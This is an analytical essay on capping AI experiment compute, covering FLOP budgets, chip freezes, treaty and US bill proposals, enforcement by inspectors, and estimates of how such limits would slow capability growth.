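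| Limit | Research compute per month | Largest experiment | Speed test on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP per training run | 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed |
| Budget of 10²³ FLOP a month | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP, or more if unused allowances carry over | Allowed for up to three days |
| Cap of 100 H100s | 10²³ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it runs for a year | Forbidden |
| Freeze on the supply of chips | 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at first | 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it runs for a month | Allowed |

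A freeze on chip supply would at first only stop the total number of chips from growing, and the largest developers could still expand for a while by taking chips from others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 and that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of them. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half, so they could roughly double their compute without new chips if they outbid everyone else. They could also shift chips from serving customers to research.

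FLOP budgets and hardware caps apply to each actor, so their effect on the whole field depends on how many actors there are. For example, 1,000 groups with 100 H100s each would together have 10²⁶ FLOP a month, about an eighth of the example developer's research compute. If they published their results, that compute could support a lot of shared work on optimizers and other methods that researchers can judge from small runs. But no group could do a run at 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 100 H100s more than eight years.

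### Chips that serve customers can also run experiments

A research budget is hard to enforce when the same company also runs models for customers. The example developer uses another 850,000 chips to serve customers. If it secretly ran experiments on 1% of them, it would gain 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, 85 times a research budget of 10²³ FLOP. To enforce the budget, a government must either limit all of the company's compute or find a reliable way to distinguish experiments from customer use.

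Limiting all compute is simpler, but at these levels it would end the company's business, because a hundred H100s cannot serve hundreds of millions of users. A total limit loose enough to keep the service running would let the company shift compute from serving customers to running experiments.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes minimum shares of compute for particular uses. In its example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including training new models. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the shares. The paper also suggests a temporary version in which all compute must go to customers.

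For the example developer, a 5% limit would allow 85,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the half it used for research and training. That is still enough for eight runs a month of 10²⁵ FLOP each. The compute allowed under a percentage limit also grows as the company adds chips. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate 5% of its chips would equal today's research compute in about 20 months. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the percentage accordingly, which could keep the limit from loosening this way if the measurements are good enough.

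Technical checks could support the auditors. Scher and colleagues point out that with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Inspectors could therefore use slow cables to connect the chips that serve customers. They could also rerun a sample of a company's declared jobs to see whether the results match.

Slow connections between servers would hinder large training runs more than small experiments, because an experiment that fits in one server doesn't need fast connections to others. The nanoGPT speedrun, for example, runs on eight chips in a single server. Reinforcement learning is hard to classify as training or inference, because much of its compute goes to producing the model's attempts, which is inference. A cap on experiments therefore needs finer monitoring than a ban on large training runs.

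Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that tamper-proof monitoring built into chips might take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on inspectors in the data centers. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the chips would have to be off. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett calls turning the chips off a last resort, because it would also eliminate the economic benefits of running existing models.

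Permitted inference becomes a larger problem when models can do AI research themselves. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors would then have to check whether each use of the model was research, or allow only approved models to run. Lifland and colleagues suggest a cruder rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would slow the growth of AI labour, but auditors would still need to tell research from other uses.

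### Why two proposals also restrict research directly

Neither Scher and colleagues nor Barnett expects limits on compute to be enough. Both proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) likely to cause human extinction. Barnett worked on both, so they are not independent opinions.

The treaty would start with the United States and China and aim to include nearly every country. Its main limits are:

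| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Other training run above 10²² FLOP | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and may use only approved methods |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

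The limit on unmonitored chips also limits how fast anyone could secretly carry out an unapproved run. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore cross the lower threshold undetected, but a run large enough to be banned would be very slow.

These limits would still permit a lot of algorithmic research. At the 40% utilization used for the other examples, 16 H100s deliver about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP a month, 16 times the strict FLOP cap that Barnett gives as an example. With these chips, a laboratory could repeat Moonshot's ten small runs for Muon and AdamW about eleven times a month, but it would need seven or eight months to repeat the experiments behind a typical innovation of 2024. Inside monitored facilities, laboratories could do any number of separate runs below 10²² FLOP.

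Scher and colleagues therefore want the law to forbid research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict research on distributed training and better AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers.

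Their main reason is that better methods steadily weaken a limit on training runs. Training DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over four times the proposed ceiling. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, an equally capable model would fit under the ceiling after 16 months. If it falls tenfold a year, that would take less than eight months. At 1.5-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues suggest for small-scale pre-training, it would take about three and a half years.

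Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency, which would give governments little time to lower the thresholds. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. A new approach to AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly matter. A cap on experiment compute offers little protection against such an approach, since the experiments needed to discover it could be small.

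Barnett similarly concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. In his earlier study of caps, he also recommends combining them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

The list of approved methods may be the most useful addition to a compute cap, because it makes a discovery harder to exploit even when nobody prevented it. Someone might secretly discover a better method on 16 chips, but could not legally use it in a run above 10²² FLOP. If inspectors found an unknown method in such a run, that would be evidence of forbidden research.

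Watching researchers is the part of the plan most likely to fail as AI improves. It depends on only a small number of people having the skills to contribute, which Scher and colleagues put at thousands or tens of thousands. They also judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. That judgment now looks outdated, because AI agents set records in the nanoGPT speedrun and work on the efficiency of OpenAI's own models. Barnett acknowledges that restrictions aimed at people would be far less effective once AI systems can automate the research.

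### The US bills of 2026

No country has adopted a treaty of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none sets a numerical limit on total compute or on experiments.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model. This requirement would not directly restrict earlier experiments or models that a company keeps for its own researchers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, and its evaluations would do little to limit the amount of research.

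The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to a cap. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow. The office could also require limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Experiment compute and the AI labour used for research are both plausibly such inputs. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the draft would in effect allow the office to ban fully automated AI research.

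A company under a limit on capability growth could keep experimenting and save its improvements for later, as long as its models stayed within the limit. A limit on inputs would reduce the number of improvements it found. The draft leaves the choice between the two kinds of limit to the regulator.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, it will have eight times as much by then, so even a tenfold cut would leave it with 80% of the experiment compute it has today. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but that power is separate from a lasting limit on research. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and Congress has passed none of the three bills.

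### How much slower progress would be

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, gives the most explicit estimate of how reducing compute would affect progress. It measures capability by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI systems can complete half of the time. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and only experiment compute improves efficiency.

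If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a rate proportional to it. With the paper's estimates, this gives:

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + 0.95 × growth of experiment compute)

The growth rates are logarithmic, so fourfold growth a year counts as ln 4, or 1.39. If both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year, the time horizon grows at a rate of 1.23, so it doubles about every seven months. This matches the trend that METR measured from 2019 to 2025. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

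Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. These delays would happen without any government limit. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training and experiment compute slow together, so a cap on experiments alone would have a smaller effect.

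The size of that difference depends on labour. The version in the paper's appendix includes human researchers, giving them about two thirds of the weight in research and compute the remaining third. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. The table applies both versions to a freeze, again assuming compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year.

| Policy | Growth of time horizon, compute only | Growth of time horizon, with labour |
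|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% |
| Experiment compute frozen | 51% | 80% |
| Training compute frozen | 49% | 35% |
| Both frozen | 0% | 14% |

*Long-run growth rates as a share of the rate without limits.*

Accounting for labour barely changes the paper's result for a slowdown in all compute, but it greatly changes the case for capping experiments. A freeze on experiment compute halves the growth of capability if labour is useless on its own, but reduces it by only a fifth if labour can replace experiments as easily as the appendix assumes. That assumption probably overstates how easily labour could replace experiments under a severe cap, since it lets extra researchers make up for any loss of compute.

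A freeze would also take time to have its full effect. Suppose efficiency has been growing 3.7-fold a year and β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1. In the version without labour, methods would still become about five times as efficient over three years of frozen experiment compute, compared with about 52 times without the freeze.

In the version without labour, a cut that stays proportional to a growing total instead causes a fixed delay. If a rule cuts research and training compute tenfold and both then grow fourfold a year as before, a company takes 20 months to regain its earlier compute, and it stays about 20 months behind its old path. The 5% share in the plan by Lifland and colleagues would have roughly this effect if nobody tightened it. A limit of 15%, the figure Larsen and Dean use, gives a delay of about ten months by the same method, close to their own rough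 estimate of a year.

There is little evidence for the model's claim that experiments drive algorithmic progress, which is the part that matters most for a cap. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked the model against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose larger and smaller models use the same methods. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. The fit is good, but it tests only the effect of training compute. The claim about experiments is also hard to test with historical data, because experiment compute and research staff grew at the same time.

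The fit also flattens slightly for the largest models. When the paper accounts for this, the delays get longer, from two years to seven for one-week tasks. AI labour would shorten the delays. The model assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion, and the paper says the model would stop being accurate if one began. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder slowdown from limited compute because companies would respond by investing more in algorithms.

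### Costs and replies

A cap would restrict useful experiments along with dangerous ones. Barnett acknowledges that slower algorithmic progress delays AI's benefits as well as its risks, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial capabilities among the drawbacks of their treaty. Safety research is a particular concern because its methods, like training methods, may work in small models but fail in larger ones.

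Both groups would make exceptions. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body exempt safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even from the 10²⁴ limit. Their ordinary thresholds also leave room for safety work on existing models. A team could train DeepSeek's V4-Pro on about 34 billion further tokens before it reached 10²² FLOP and needed approval. Exempting safety research gives companies a reason to label other research as safety work. Lifland and colleagues avoid having to judge which research qualifies by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company would gain little from hiding capability research there if its competitors could read it, though any useful improvements would also reach everyone.

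Limits also favour anyone with hidden or exempt chips. Barnett is concerned about smuggled chips, military data centers that states will not open to inspectors, and governments that stockpile chips before a treaty starts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100. An undetected site gives its owner a larger advantage under a stricter cap. A site with 1,000 H100s would provide ten times the compute allowed by a cap of 100, but would add only 1% to the compute allowed by a cap of 100,000.

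Scher and colleagues reply that, besides using satellite images, inspectors could track chips from the factory, examine sales records and power use, and hear from whistleblowers. A secret program would also need skilled researchers, and someone might notice their absence from public work. These checks should make a large secret program risky, but they seem much less effective against a small one in which AI systems do the research.

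A country that acts alone faces a similar problem with foreign competitors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of a US pause. Lifland and colleagues are more optimistic about acting alone, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and fewer American methods to copy. The evidence that followers learn a lot from leaders supports this view, but it does not show that a follower would stop once it caught up.

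Monitoring also has political drawbacks. The treaty would have governments watch researchers as well as count chips, and part of the appeal of a compute cap was that they could avoid watching researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that letting a few people control a superintelligence would threaten freedom more, and that narrow rules and shared international control could limit abuse. Their argument will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is fairly close.

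Progress could also rebound when a cap ends, because researchers would have accumulated untested ideas and might still have the chips to test them. The example developer could test 1,000 ideas at 10²³ FLOP each in three or four days. Testing all of them at 10²⁵ FLOP each would take about a year, so the backlog would clear quickly only if small tests could eliminate most of the ideas first.

The size of the rebound depends on the limit's design. Companies would have to wait for factories to make more chips after a freeze on chip supply ended, whereas after a cap on research alone they could move chips from customers to experiments at once. Scher and colleagues note a related danger, that if chips are left in place, a country that abandoned the treaty could quickly start a large training run. Their draft therefore allows a limit on yearly chip production, with enough new chips to replace old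 ones and modestly expand approved uses. A government could also raise a cap in steps and test the new models after each step, which would slow the rebound as long as companies still obeyed the cap.

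## How the dependence on large experiments could change

A cap that slows research this year may have a different effect in five years, because the amount of compute that useful experiments need is changing. Experiments have been getting larger, which makes a fixed cap stricter over time, but better methods loosen it by reducing the compute each test needs. Researchers may also change what they look for. Much recent progress has come from data and reinforcement learning, which need different experiments from pre-training research.

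### The growth of experiments

The compute behind the innovations in Barnett's catalogue grew 2.53-fold a year, or about 100-fold over five years. He projects that the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP. If the same growth continues past 2028, a laboratory with a fixed budget of 10²³ FLOP a month will soon be unable to do typical work.

| Year | Compute for the median innovation | Time needed at 10²³ FLOP a month |
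|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 months |
| 2030 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years |
| 2033 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 86 years |

The figure in the last row could be 19 years or 370 years if growth after 2028 is at either end of Barnett's 95% interval. In all three cases, by 2033 the cap would allow only methods that take far less compute than the median.

Some of the growth that the table counts as need probably happened because researchers had more compute available. Frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year over the same period, while experiments shrank relative to the frontier by about half each year, or 30-fold over five years. Developers still adopted the results, which suggests that experiments don't have to stay at a constant fraction of frontier compute. (The catalogue leaves out most later confirmation runs, which may have kept pace with the frontier.) Contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun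 also kept finding improvements for two years on models of the same small size. For optimizers and similar components, researchers with more chips may have run larger tests than they needed. This explanation is less plausible for reinforcement learning, which doesn't work on a model too weak to succeed occasionally.

The need for large confirmation runs also depends on the size of final training runs, which may be growing more slowly than outsiders assume. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, and many used far less. A test at 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or ten months of the example budget. The same test for a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than four years of it.

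### Cheaper tests of the same capability

Some experiments need a model with a particular level of ability, and better methods reduce the compute needed to train one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress reduced the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's prediction error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, almost exactly as fast as published experiments grew. Researchers could have used less compute each year by keeping the quality of their test models constant, but they used more to train better models.

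The effect on a fixed budget depends on what makes a test informative. The table assumes a budget of 10²³ FLOP a month, a current frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and efficiency that keeps improving at the GPT-2 rate.

| What a useful test requires | Tests possible now | Tests possible after five years |
|---|---|---|
| A model as capable as one that takes 10²² FLOP today | 10 a month | About 1,100 a month |
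| A thousandth of a frontier run, with the frontier frozen | One every 5 months | One every 5 months |
| A thousandth of a frontier run, with the frontier growing fivefold a year | One every 5 months | One every 1,300 years |

If a government capped experiments but let final training runs grow, the cap would become stricter every year for work that has to track the frontier and looser for work that only needs a model of fixed ability. Over a few years, this difference could matter more than the initial level of the cap.

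A cap would also slow the improvements that reduce the compute each test needs. If the cap reduced yearly efficiency growth from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold, the laboratory in the first row could run about 100 tests a month after five years instead of 1,100. Methods that uncapped researchers publish would make up part of the difference.

Diminishing returns, by contrast, increase the compute needed per discovery. Two training runs with the same recipe end with slightly different errors because each starts from different random parameters. To detect a small improvement, researchers have to run the old and new recipes several times each and compare the average errors. The uncertainty of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs to detect with the same confidence. A laboratory whose remaining ideas are each worth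 1% therefore needs 100 times as many runs to detect each improvement as one whose ideas are worth 10%, which is enough to cancel five years of efficiency gains at the GPT-2 rate.

### Methods that suit the available compute

Past growth in compute may have influenced which methods researchers discovered. Economists call this kind of effect directed technical change. People who develop new techniques concentrate on whatever pays best, which can mean using a lot of a plentiful resource or saving one that is scarce and therefore expensive.

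Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI developers found methods suited to large runs because their runs were growing. Suppose a laboratory must choose between an idea that doubles training efficiency at every scale and one that improves it 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× at 10²⁵. A laboratory that expects to train at 10²⁵ FLOP will choose the second idea, and one that can never exceed 10²⁰ will choose the first. After a decade of growing compute, most known methods would be of the second kind, even if ideas of the first kind were just as common and as easy to find. The past importance of scale-dependent methods would then be weak evidence about what researchers could achieve under a cap.

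Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on scaling to slow progress, because most of the gains they identified grew with the size of training runs. If training compute stayed fixed, researchers would need new discoveries to replace that growth. Cunningham and colleagues list algorithmic progress's past dependence on growing compute as one reason to doubt that AI progress could sustain itself.

Progress on small models has been faster than Gundlach and colleagues' results imply. Their estimate for small-scale pre-training, about 1.5-fold a year, compounds to 17-fold over seven years, while the GPT-2 calculation gives 700-fold over the same period. In the speedrun, training time fell 33-fold in about two years, whereas a rate of 1.5-fold a year would have cut it by a little more than half. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Gundlach and colleagues left out improvements in data, and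 both of the faster figures measure time, so they include better use of the chips. Speedrun contestants also optimize for one target and borrow ideas from research on large models. Still, people who set out to improve small models have evidently made large gains.

Davidson proposes a way for companies to measure how much of their progress depends on growing compute. In his invented example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods appear to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. The company then trains another model with the 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching that model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the apparent progress came from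 using the new methods with more compute. Davidson guesses that the difference between the two measurements is also small at real companies, because they probably compare models only a few months apart.

That guess is compatible with Gundlach's result, because the two concern different lengths of time. Compute grows only a few-fold from one model to the next, which adds little to a method's value, but the transformer has benefited from years of this growth. A freeze on training compute might therefore prevent little scale-dependent progress in its first year or two, but a long freeze might prevent much more unless researchers redirect their work. They would probably redirect some of it, since they would have a strong reason to, but nobody knows how much of the lost progress that would recover.

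### Progress from data

Better data may explain more of the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability than better algorithms do. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At his best guess of tenfold progress a year, DeepSeek-V3's training recipe would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. The two networks are too similar for design changes to explain a gain that large.

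Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best case for data as the main cause of progress. Early language models trained on largely unprocessed web pages. Developers now filter the text, adjust the mixture of sources, and generate synthetic text for the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. Synthetic data and distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Ho isn't sure data explains enough of the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

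A compute cap would restrict the experiments that show which data help, but a company could still pay experts to write examples or check answers. In a simple test of a data filter, a laboratory might train two models with a billion parameters each, one on 20 billion tokens of filtered text and the other on 20 billion tokens of unfiltered text. That takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the laboratory could run about four such tests a month even under Barnett's example cap of 10²¹ FLOP.

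However, testing data filters on small models can mislead. Suppose a strict filter keeps 5% of a collection of 10 trillion tokens. The remaining 500 billion are plenty for a small model, but a model that trains on 15 trillion tokens would see every passage 30 times and learn little from the later repetitions. A weaker filter might be better for the larger model. Researchers who anticipate this problem can test for it with small models by shrinking the collection in proportion to the training run.

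Data work at the scale of a complete model takes much more compute. For Olmo 3, experiments on mid-training and data mixing took 2.4 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization, that is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would use up a budget of 10²³ FLOP a month for almost three years. Even at 10% utilization, the experiments would use nine months of that budget. Generating synthetic data adds to the total. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so generating a trillion tokens with a model that has 37 billion active parameters takes at least 7.4 × 10²² FLOP. A cap that covers only training experiments would not restrict this generation, because it is inference.

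### Reinforcement learning and reasoning at inference

Models can also improve greatly after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pre-training error, but o3 scored 149 on a general index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training error than o3 but scored 137 on the same index.

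The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal pre-training error, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models seem to have caused the acceleration, with a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times faster than that of other models.

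If progress keeps shifting towards reinforcement learning, a cap on experiment compute will probably become more effective. Khatri and colleagues judged single components with tests of 16,000 GPU-hours. On GB200 chips, one such test takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 40 times as much as Moonshot's ten small runs for comparing two optimizers combined. Much of the work in reinforcement learning also goes into environments, the tasks and scoring rules from which a model learns. People or AI systems can write these without running large experiments, but they need a capable model to test whether it learns anything useful from an environment or can score well by cheating.

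Research on using finished models better reduces the dependence on large experiments, because it can be tested with little compute. Suppose researchers test a new method for directing a model's reasoning on 500 problems, with eight attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, the test takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Barnett's example cap would allow more than 150 such tests a month. Work on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, also needs little compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes stages that build on one another, in which pre-training gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. On this view, work on harnesses could continue under almost any cap, but it would gradually run out of abilities to exploit unless someone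 trained a better model.

Companies don't publish enough to show what the balance is. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute developers use to run models for research, and hardly any on what they spend on data.

### Improvements that researchers can prove correct

Some improvements need no training run because they perform the same calculation in fewer steps or less time. For example, Strassen's algorithm, published in 1969, multiplies two 2×2 matrices using seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, along with some extra additions. Each number in the formula can stand for a block of a larger matrix, so using the method once on two large matrices saves an eighth of the multiplications. A few lines of algebra prove that the answer is the same, so no experiment is needed to confirm it.

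The proof doesn't show that a real chip will run faster. The additions take time, the chip has to move more data, and rounding errors can be larger with low-precision numbers. Researchers have to measure these effects, but a short speed test is enough.

In 2026, for example, Khona and colleagues at Nvidia wrote software to speed up the Muon optimizer without changing its calculations. Those calculations can take up half of the training time in a standard implementation, and removing all of that overhead would then make training twice as fast. Very large models whose chips already divide the work well have almost no overhead left to remove.

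Exact improvements of this kind therefore tend to offer limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that runs at 50% of a chip's possible efficiency, whose speed can at most double. They expect AI systems to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less where checking takes a lot of compute, as in designing new networks. That could produce a spurt of progress that ends once the easily checked parts approach their limits.

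A cap on experiments would do almost nothing to prevent such a spurt, although most of these improvements save time without reducing the number of operations. Proof is unlikely to replace experiments more generally. A mathematician can prove that two programs compute the same thing, but can't prove that a new network predicts human writing better than an old one, because nobody has a mathematical description of human writing.

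### The acceleration in pre-training during 2026

The clearest sign that the rate of progress can change suddenly comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's models. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that always gives it 43% scores about 0.85.

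Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for its own code. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. The two lines give an average fall of about 0.047 a year over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to November 2026, only twice the earlier rate. Part of the recent speed may therefore be OpenAI catching up after a long delay.

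The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and changed how it divides text into tokens during the period.

If the acceleration is real, it could come from more compute, better methods or AI researchers, each with a different implication for a cap. OpenAI has not published the training compute, which Raschka says he would most like to see on the chart. As a rough calculation, suppose log-perplexity falls from 0.85 to 0.694 in a year and is normally proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. With unchanged methods, that fall would take 58 times as much compute, or 18 times as much if the exponent were −0.07. Better methods or data would have to account for any part of the fall that growth in compute does not explain.

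| Growth in training compute over the year | Gain from methods, exponent 0.05 | Gain from methods, exponent 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58× | 18× |
| 5-fold | 12× | 3.6× |
| 20-fold | 2.9× | 0.9× |

*The starting value and exponents are illustrative, and the calculation ignores any error that no model could avoid.*

If compute grew 20-fold, better methods may have contributed little or nothing, so a ceiling on training runs would have prevented most of the acceleration and a cap on experiments would have added little. If compute hardly grew, methods improved very quickly, and the effect of a cap would have depended on the size of the experiments that produced those improvements. McCandlish's statement about Claude makes rapid improvement in methods plausible at Anthropic, but it isn't evidence about OpenAI.

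A mixture of human research and additional compute fits the timing well. gw notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training during those two years. According to gw, GPT-6.2 Astra or a model built on the same pre-training followed five to six months after Spud, enough time for one more large run of three to four months. If this is right, a cap starting in early 2026 would have come too late, because the research was already done. A cap in 2024 might have prevented some of it, but the delay also shows that researchers can improve methods for years without a successful larger run, then apply all of the improvements once one becomes possible.

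AI systems that do research are the explanation with the most serious consequences. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. The evidence that AI has already sped up progress is weaker. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that began that year, looks at each company's capability scores separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's had the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning. This argument concerns capability scores, though, so it cannot settle what happened to pre-training in 2026.

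Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI systems would have to contribute before progress could sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that a given percentage rise in research effort eventually produces the same percentage rise in efficiency. Each additional point must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for every gain to lead to a further gain of the same size. A very rough calculation from engineers' reports puts the actual figure at about 9%. At 9%, each gain leads to another about 0.6 times as large, and the whole series adds up to 2.4 times the original gain.

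Below the threshold, AI labour multiplies the gains from growth in other inputs but cannot replace that growth indefinitely. A cap on experiment compute would then reduce both the original gains and the further gains that follow from them. Above the threshold, progress could accelerate even with a fixed supply of compute, unless the shortage of experiments reduced how much AI researchers could contribute. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. A cap meant to limit this feedback would be more effect​ive if the government imposed it early and counted the chips that run AI researchers as well as those that run experiments.

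The fall in log-perplexity may also overstate how much progress in models' usefulness has sped up. The acceleration does not appear in two broader measures of capability, including the Epoch Capabilities Index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

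### Limiting prediction error instead of compute

Pachocki wants developers to use these measurements to slow down. He proposes that they set shared limits based on perplexity and other measures, and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

Such a limit would avoid the problem that led to proposals for capping experiments. When methods improve, a model needs less compute to reach a given log-perplexity, but the limit stays the same. A regulator could tell whether a model exceeded the limit without knowing how much research the company had done or how efficient its methods had become. But the regulator would need access to the model, so the limit would be much less useful against secret projects than counting chips would be.

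The number is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 120 for each. The model that divides the passage into 150 tokens scores 0.80, and the one that uses 200 scores 0.60. Regulators could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens.

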